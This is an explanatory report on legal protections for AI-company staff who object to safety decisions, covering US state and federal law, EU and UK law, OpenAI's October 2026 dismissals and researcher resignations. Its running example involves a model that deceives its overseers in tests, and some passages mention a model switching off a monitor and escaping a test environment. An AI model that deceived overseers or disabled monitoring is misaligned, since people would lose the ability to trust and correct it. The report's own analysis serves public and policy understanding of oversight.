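Illinois enacted its AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its whistleblower section, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, largely copies the one in California's SB 53, with the same covered employees and the same threshold for a catastrophic risk. One improvement is that covered employees can also report to the state emergency agency that receives the companies' incident reports. SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these requirements as going beyond California's.

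Illinois offers more protection through its general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends. The act protects any employee who believes in good faith that she is reporting a substantial and specific danger. She keeps that protection even if her belief turns out to be unreasonable, whereas she might lose it in California.

The act also covers reports to board members, so an evaluator in Illinois could send her results straight to a director. The company couldn't lawfully punish her for doing so if she honestly believed that the returned model was dangerous enough for the act to apply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its staff that right for an ordinary disagreement.

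SB 315 adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the new AI law. The act's clauses on breaches of law in general and on dangers to the public specify who must receive the disclosure, but the new clause doesn't. An employee could argue that it therefore protects her even if she tells a journalist. A company would answer that legislators can't have meant to allow disclosure of its confidential files to the press just by not naming a recipient. No court has yet ruled on this. Either way, the clause covers only violations, so it would not protect somebody who went to the press about a lawful decision.

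Some of the drafting will make the law harder to use:

- Large developers don't have to follow a published framework until 1 January 2028. During 2027, an employee who reports that a return to service broke the framework may not be reporting a breach of Illinois law.
- The AI law creates no right to sue for breaches of it, so a punished employee would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act. That act doesn't list a colleague who investigates complaints but supervises nobody, although the AI law does.
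- The law exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests. The whistleblower provisions are in section 20, and section 30 is about something else. This looks like a slip, but until legislators fix it, somebody could argue that the state must release her report.

From 2028, large developers must also pay for an annual independent audit of whether they have complied with the law's main safety duties, including the duty to follow their framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and would be an obvious person for an overruled evaluator to talk to. The Whistleblower Act may protect that conversation, because it covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation under contract to the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of them. But the auditor checks compliance, and could accept a return to service as compliant without agreeing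 that it was wise.

The large AI companies employ far fewer people in Illinois than in California, so Illinois's employee protections will cover few of the people who test frontier models.

### How serious must the danger be?

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the law that protects federal whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this law has used the standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The paper describes New York as the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of legal violations, but it overlooks Illinois.

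In the best-known case, Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep people safe. The federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually got her job back. Courts in New York and Illinois don't have to apply the same test to their own laws, but its three factors are a sensible way for an evaluator to organise a report.

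Her evidence is good on the first two points. She has measured how often the model deceives in conditions like those in which it failed before, and the danger begins when the model returns to service. The company will reply that ordinary work rarely resembles her tests, so she should say which real tasks do. The third point depends on what the model is doing. Three false claims about unread documents in a marketing department would not endanger anyone. She has a much stronger case if the model controls laboratory equipment, or if it switched off a monitor and can attack computer networks.

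Probably none of these laws would protect staff who report only a vague fear that deceptive models will become dangerous in future. This excludes some of AI safety staff's biggest concerns. For example, a researcher may oppose a model's return mainly because it sets a precedent for more capable models next year. That is a reasonable argument to make inside a company but a poor basis for a legal claim.

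### The federal AI whistleblower bill

No federal law protects private-sector AI staff simply for reporting a danger. The most ambitious proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced with colleagues from both parties. It would protect reports of any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Of the measures in the table, it comes closest to describing a wrongful return to service, in which the company found a danger and, according to the evaluator, responded badly.

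She would need only a reasonable belief that this had happened. The executive could still argue that retraining and monitoring the model was an appropriate response, and the word "appropriately" is vague enough that a court could agree with him. But they would be arguing about the safety decision itself, whereas under most existing law she has to find a rule that the decision broke.

The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies would fit that description, but the bill might not have protected him for sending it to OpenAI's board. This is because the bill covers reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem, and an outside director arguably does not work for the company.

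The bill would give contractors and former staff the same rights as employees. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original bill already covers them. A person who wins a claim would get their job back with double back pay. No contract could force a person with a claim into private arbitration.

An employee would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it had not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but it borrows its complaint procedure from the law that protects airline workers, which gives them 90 days to complain. An employee who waited a year could therefore have missed the deadline for the complaint she must make before suing.

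The bill has made little progress. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day, where it remained more than a year later, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in favour of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it, the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires.

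A narrower bill that followed in October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The FTC acts against companies that deceive their customers, so it might be a suitable place to report a company that advertised a returned model as honest when its own tests showed otherwise.

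Congress could also remove protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law suspended the duty to follow a safety framework, employees in California and New York could no longer report a violation of the framework as a breach of law, even if the states' general whistleblower laws remained in force.

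### When the company misleads investors

Securities law can protect an evaluator if the company has told investors something false about the model. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Congress wrote the main whistleblower provisions into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and into the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Neither act makes a dangerous product a violation in itself.

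Two of these protections apply even at privately owned companies. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from talking to the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A 2024 complaint to the SEC concerned OpenAI's contracts. The SEC enforces the rule, though, and an employee can't sue her company for breaking it.

The Dodd-Frank Act lets an employee sue for double back pay over retaliation, but only if she reported to the SEC before the company punished her. The Supreme Court settled this in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* in 2018. An employee who is fired after complaining only to her manager has no claim under the act. This is a problem for AI staff, whose companies encourage them to raise concerns internally first. Unlike the other laws in the table, Dodd-Frank also offers whistleblowers a share of the fine. If the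 SEC collects more than $1 million because of an employee's information, she can receive 10% to 30% of it.

Once a company goes public, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud to a supervisor or an internal investigator. The law covers companies whose shares or other securities are registered for public trading, along with their subsidiaries, and it can also protect contractors' staff. An employee who faces retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and the company can't force her into arbitration. American employees of Google and Meta already have these rights because both companies' shares trade publicly.

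A public company also makes many more statements that staff can compare with what they know. Suppose the company promises investors in its prospectus that it keeps deceptive models out of service until it has fixed them. An evaluator with a memo showing that it returned an unfixed model to service would have something to report, if the promise was important enough to affect investors' decisions. But if the company had warned in the prospectus that models may deceive their overseers and that it may use them anyway, the same return to service would mislead nobody. Good lawyers include such warnings, so an objector may gain less than she expects when her company goes public.

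### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections that each member state must write into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before that date, the directive protected a person who made a report about an AI model only if the report also concerned a subject already on the directive's list, such as product safety or personal data.

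The EU whistleblower directive also requires a breach, but a bad safety judgement is more likely to count as one under EU law than under SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own rules and follow them, while the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to things like public health and safety. An evaluator could argue that returning a deceptive model to service with weak safeguards breaks that duty, even if the company's framework allows it. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if it is technically lawful. The company would answer that it assessed the risk, took measures and reached a reasonable conclusion. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, might well agree.

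The directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who work for a supplier, which should include the staff of an outside testing firm. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The company can't hold an employee liable for revealing trade secrets if she needed to reveal them to expose the breach. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for treating her that way.

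She can report to the authorities without telling the company first. She can go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The second condition matters more to her because three months is a long time to wait when the model is already back in service.

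In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously. Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if their own government had no experts to receive them. They can do this because the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so a decision made in San Francisco can breach it.

An evaluator who works in San Francisco doesn't gain European employment protection by using the tool, so she would have to rely on American law if her company found out and dismissed her. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among its recipients, and a court would have to decide whether "government or law enforcement agency" in section 1102.5 includes foreign agencies. New York's definition of a public body lists only American institutions. An American evaluator who writes to Brussels therefore relies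 mainly on her anonymity, which is weak protection if she ran the tests herself. She would be safer reporting to California first. Her colleagues in Dublin, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices, could send the same report with the directive's protection.

### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is based in London, so British law covers many of the people who test its models. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects a worker who discloses information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including cases where somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The act does not require a breach of law or a minimum number of victims.

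The word "likely" could be a problem for the evaluator. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), which concerned a possible breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal read it as more probable than not. A company could argue that a 1.5% rate of deception makes harm unlikely, but the test in the act is whether people are likely to be endangered, which is easier to show than likely harm. If a single deception could put a patient at risk and the model does thousands of such tasks, patients are very probably in danger.

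She can tell her employer on these terms. If she reports outside the company, the law encourages her to go to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on an official list. The list has no entry for AI safety, though it includes the Information Commissioner for matters such as data protection. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and is the British body best able to understand her results, but it isn't on the list.

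The law may still protect a report to the institute as a wider disclosure, on stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet a further condition, which an overruled evaluator satisfies because she has already told her employer substantially the same thing. The same route could cover a report to a journalist, but a tribunal considers who received the information and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence, so a report to a government institute would be much easier to defend.

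A contract can't take these rights away, and a tribunal can award uncapped compensation. A dismissed employee can also apply, within seven days of the dismissal, for a temporary order that keeps her pay going until the hearing.

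## Can a lab dismiss staff over how they raised a concern?

A company that is barred from punishing an employee for a protected report can still dismiss her for mishandling confidential information. Safety staff handle a lot of such information, and an evaluator who argues against a model's return to service will probably have discussed her results with colleagues, managers and perhaps outside experts. If the company dismisses her, the dispute may be about whom she told and how, with little attention to whether she was right. OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers had a public dispute of this kind in October 2026.

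### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

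OpenAI also ended its second pause on frontier training on 1 October. No public evidence links the restart to the dismissals.

The three stayed silent for a week. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes much of the letter. The researchers denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported worries on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

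According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak believed that his close contact with the outside evaluators fitted those policies. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, with the support of OpenAI executives and board members. The letter also says he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

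Each of them also described on X the reason OpenAI gave. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR.

Balesni gives a similar account. He says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. "I never shared company IP," he wrote in a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that the stated reason hid another.

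In Wang's account, which does not involve METR, OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's denial: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also praised the three for their work and their willingness to challenge ideas. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once,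 and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI did not say.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. OpenAI agreed with these requests and added that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A research leader had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed.

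The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI says it objected to how the three handled information. Both could describe the same conversations. Wang's account also fits OpenAI's statement that the violations went beyond its work with an evaluator. The two sides disagree about whether the conduct broke a rule the researchers could have known about, and whether it was the real reason for dismissing them. Neither side has published documents that would settle these questions.

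According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs. OpenAI had let Redwood and METR examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, so it had authorised some contact with Redwood. The reports do not establish what the Signal chats contained or whether they concerned that work.

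On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed, though by OpenAI's account that pause had ended four weeks earlier.

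### Who has to prove what?

Employers in California can dismiss most staff at any time without giving a reason. If OpenAI gave Korbak nothing in writing, that alone was not unlawful. To challenge a dismissal as retaliation, an employee has to bring a claim, and section 1102.6 of the Labor Code divides the burden of proof between the two sides. SB 53 has almost the same rule for covered employees.

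The employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, though it need not have been the only or main reason. If she does, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In California, "clear and convincing" means highly probable, a much harder standard to meet than more likely than not.

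The state's supreme court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. The company later dismissed Lawson, citing poor performance.

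A federal trial judge had ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that this explanation was a pretext. The supreme court said that was the wrong test, because an employee does not have to disprove the employer's reason. Lawson could win even if his sales were poor, provided his complaints had contributed to the dismissal and PPG could not prove that it would have dismissed him without them.

Employers do sometimes meet the standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, also from 2022, an appeal court ruled for a county that said it had acted because an employee was insubordinate and dishonest. But the employer has to prove that it *would* have dismissed the employee anyway, not just that its rules allowed it to. Many companies have confidentiality rules broad enough to let them dismiss a large part of their staff.

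The timing of a punishment may also help the employee. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code presumes retaliation if an employer punishes somebody within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including a report under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption. Section 98.6 does not mention SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so a covered employee who reported a danger but not a violation of law may not get this presumption.

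Suppose that the evaluator in the invented example tells her manager that the model's return broke the company's safety framework. She then sends the same results to METR without permission, and the company dismisses her. Her report to the manager is protected and her message to METR is not. She has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company will answer that it would have dismissed anybody who sent test results outside. A court could look at several things:

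- whether the company had written down the rule before she broke it, and whether she knew of it
- whether it had dismissed other people for similar sharing when they had raised no concern
- whether those who decided to dismiss her knew about her report
- whether they began to investigate her before or after she made it

The last of these can be the hardest to judge. If the company searched her messages only because she had made a report, and then found a real breach, she can argue that it would never have found the breach otherwise. The company can reply that it can't ignore a leak just because of how it found out. A judge would want to know what prompted the search and whether the company normally does such searches.

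This is also why giving reasons only orally does little to help a company in court. It may lawfully give no reason when it dismisses someone, but months later it will have to prove its reason to a high standard, and notes from the time are the best evidence it could have.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about the October dismissals to apply these steps to them.

### An outside evaluator is not a listed recipient

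The burden of proof helps an employee only if her report was protected, which depends on whom she told. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 includes private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

Soon after the first reports, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that Californian law does not protect disclosures to "private third parties or the press" (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said that this did not make the dismissals right or acceptable, and that he would withhold judgement until more was known. Nolan concluded that, on the facts public by 5 October, the researchers probably would not legally qualify as whistleblowers.

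Legal protection can depend more on who receives a report than on its content. If the evaluator tells her manager that the model deceived its overseers in 3 of 200 tests, and believes with good reason that returning it to service broke the framework, the law protects her, but it doesn't protect her for telling an evaluator at METR the same thing. This is true even if the company has invited METR to investigate the same model, because METR's staff are neither employees with authority to investigate nor people with authority over her. If she reports to the Attorney General and then to METR, the company can still punish her for the report to METR, provided it can prove that the report to the Attorney General played no part in its decision.

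There are decent reasons for the law to treat disclosures to officials differently from disclosures to private organisations. An official has legal duties about how to handle a company's secrets, and voters can replace the people in charge, while a private organisation has only the duties it has agreed to. Many groups call themselves AI safety organisations, and if the law protected disclosures to all of them, an employee could give a company's secrets to almost anybody.

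These reasons are weaker when the company has chosen the evaluator, because the evaluator has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and may understand the results better than any state agency. Legislators could protect staff who speak to a company-appointed evaluator about the matter it was appointed to examine. That would cover an employee whose job is to talk to METR, but not one who sends files to an acquaintance at another organisation.

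Until they do, an evaluator should report to a listed recipient before an outside one. If her job includes talking to outsiders, she should ask for written instructions on what she may share, with whom and through which systems, because a manager who says "use your judgement" in a meeting may remember it differently after an incident. She should also avoid disappearing messages for work. People often use them for good security reasons, but once the messages are gone she can't show that they contained nothing secret.

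### Are strict information rules reasonable?

OpenAI's case for strict rules starts with security. An attacker can learn where a test environment is weak from a full account of how a model escaped it. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in this case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would interest spies and criminals. Safety advocates have often asked for more protection of such information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose dismissal also involved a shared document, had warned OpenAI that it didn't protect its secrets well enough.

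A new model design can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a company that lets its designs out may find it harder to protect them in court as trade secrets. An employee who shares information may also misjudge what is sensitive, removing the details that look dangerous to her but leaving in one that a rival would recognise at once. Companies therefore want one office to decide what goes out, and they want a record of it. Staff who use self-deleting private chats bypass that office and leave no record.

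These arguments apply whatever the employee's motives. Someone who leaks a design to a respected safety researcher has still leaked it, and a company that excused well-meant leaks would soon find it hard to punish any leak.

Critics reply that such rules let a company punish staff for how they raised a warning when it really objects to what they said. Casar wrote on the first day that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". A campaigner quoted by Common Dreams in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's calls to slow AI development with the dismissal of people hired to make it safe. Both were reacting to a news story a few hours old and had not seen the evidence.

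The more careful version of their argument is that managers have discretion over which breaches to punish. Safety staff who work with outsiders make small decisions all day about what to say. If the rules are vague or still changing, as the researchers say they were during the Hugging Face investigation, almost anyone in that job will have broken one. Managers can then overlook a breach by someone they trust and act on the same breach by someone who annoys them, perhaps without noticing. Wang's leftover access to an inbox would be a good example if her account is complete, because such access is common in large companies and few people lose their jobs over it. OpenAI has not said enough for an outsider to tell whether her account leaves out anything important.

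The researchers' public views don't settle why OpenAI dismissed them either. All three had posted on X in September about safety or in favour of pacing, which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. According to their letter, Wang had coined the term. But over a thousand employees of the leading companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown, so holding this view can hardly explain the dismissals by itself. Very few of those signatories, however, had spent the summer investigating OpenAI's most embarrassing incident.

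Each side has accepted part of the other's argument. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees asked for a "right to warn" in a letter that VentureBeat printed in full. They agreed that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but wanted companies not to retaliate against people who shared it publicly after other processes had failed. OpenAI said it still wanted outside evaluators inside the company. That requires letting some employees speak to them fairly freely.

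A company that wants both secrecy and outside scrutiny could specify in its contract with an evaluator which staff may talk to the evaluator, what subjects they may discuss and which systems they must use. It could also let the evaluator interview any employee without a manager present. If it dismisses safety staff, it could give them its reasons in writing, even if it publishes nothing. OpenAI may have sound reasons for not describing the violations publicly, since a full description could reveal the information it wants to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. Those reasons apply much less to a private letter to Korbak, who already knows what he said to METR. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

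### Is there a chilling effect?

The researchers wrote that talk about their dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang went further in a post that Forlini quotes, warning that OpenAI might dismiss other employees who voiced concerns or cooperated closely with outside safety organisations, and might never explain why. The three researchers know many people at the company and may well have heard this from some of them. But they are one side of the dispute, they had already left, and they did not say how many colleagues had told them this.

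There is very little evidence from anyone else. The research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI encourages people to raise concerns and always will, but this is the company's stated position and doesn't show how staff received it. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, perhaps out of caution or because it had nothing useful to add. Forlini describes a debate continuing inside OpenAI a week later, so the dismissals hadn't silenced everyone, at least about the dismissals themselves.

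Older evidence suggests the fear is plausible. Some staff interviewed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative expected a report to harm their working lives. The lawmakers' letter of 29 October cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is evidence that staff did speak up and that leadership overruled them. Neither source can show what changed in October, because both concern the period before the dismissals.

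What staff have become afraid to do also matters. If OpenAI's employees now think twice before discussing model designs on Signal, the company would say the rule is working. It would be a much bigger loss if an evaluator stopped writing objections to a model's return, or if the next person to hold Korbak's job told METR only what a lawyer had approved. The second change would be particularly hard to see from outside, since METR would receive less information and might not know what was missing.

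Only OpenAI could measure most of this. It could compare how many safety concerns reached its Integrity Line in the three months before 1 October and the three months after, and how many came from people who gave their names. A fall in the total, or a sharp move towards anonymous reports, would support the researchers. But the summer's incidents probably pushed reports up, so the number might have fallen anyway. An anonymous staff survey run by an outsider would be better, especially if it had separate questions about objecting to a manager, writing to the board and talking to an approved evaluator.

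## What have resignations achieved?

Safety staff who fail to persuade their company can also resign and say why, without having to meet a legal definition or wait for a director to read their email. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done this repeatedly since 2024, and one of them reached more than 100 million people overnight. Their resignations led to changes in exit contracts, drew attention and gave legislators witnesses. No resignation is publicly known to have delayed or reversed a company's decision about a particular model.

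| Who left | What they disputed | What they tried first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | How OpenAI would handle AI as capable as people | Urged the chief executive to put more into safety | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The company's priorities and the resources for safety research | Months of argument with leadership | OpenAI dissolved his team |
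| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | A contract with the Pentagon | Not public | OpenAI defended the contract |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | A contract with the Pentagon | A petition, draft contract terms and appeals to executives | No known change to the contract |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to build self-improving AI | Not public | Calls for new laws, and testimony to New York's city council |

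All five explained themselves in public, though Kokotajlo had to put his shares at risk to do it.

### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with leadership about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He named no model, although OpenAI had announced GPT-4o four days earlier.

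OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Eleven days after Leike's posts, it announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. The criticism may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also starting to train its next major model and didn't give Leike's departure as a reason. By the end of the month, Leike was doing similar work at Anthropic.

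Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had agreed but little had changed.

Kokotajlo also said that in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review such releases. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. By the time Kokotajlo made the story public in June 2024, GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year, so his disclosure came much too late to stop the test or the model's release.

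### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees turned their equity into cash. Staff couldn't sell freely because OpenAI was privately owned, so exclusion could make a large holding almost worthless.

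Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, with about $1.7 million in equity at stake. Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May, the day of Leike's posts. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. Within a week of her first story, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and had released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

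The change also reached Anthropic. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

No other resignation has produced such a clear result. Kokotajlo objected to a written term that a reporter could print and that OpenAI could delete at almost no cost. The company would find it much harder to give up a model that earns it money.

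This change lets the evaluator in the invented example resign from OpenAI and say that leadership put a model she considers unsafe back into service. She still can't publish everything she knows, because her confidentiality agreement outlasts her job and the company could argue that it covers the 200 tests and the three deceptions they found. Without those numbers, readers would have only her word against the executive's.

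### The complaint to the SEC

The exit agreements also led whistleblowers to file a complaint with the SEC, as the Washington Post reported in July 2024. They said OpenAI's contracts required staff to give up any reward for reporting to the SEC and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Terms like these could break the SEC's rule against impeding reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure terms.

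The complaint isn't publicly known to have led to a penalty, but it reached Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote to OpenAI about its contracts that August and introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill the following May. The people who complained stayed anonymous, so it isn't clear whether they had resigned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. People who had left found it much easier to sign by name, and of the seven who did, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies.

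The signatories asked companies to accept four principles, which have fared unevenly:

- **Contracts.** Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of it. OpenAI had conceded this two weeks earlier. Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.
- **Anonymous reports.** Staff should have a verifiably anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but its reports can reach directors through management.
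- **Open criticism.** Current and former staff should be free to raise risks with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets. OpenAI still treats unauthorised contact with the media as misconduct.
- **Last resort.** Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. No large developer has clearly promised this, and SB 53 doesn't require it.

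All four principles concern what staff may say and to whom. None would have let an employee keep a model out of service, so a company that adopted all four could still have overruled the evaluator and returned her model to service.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience. Coxon was not a safety official but worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In seven posts on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Leike's resignation had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February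 2026, about 1 million.

In the Axios interview *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He said he hadn't seen it do so, and he was not contesting a decision about a model. He had been there for four months, and there is no public account of him trying to change anything from inside.

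Coxon's colleagues gave his warning much of its weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Outsiders could dismiss Coxon, a pretraining researcher with four months at the company, more easily than Hubinger, who was in charge of alignment science.

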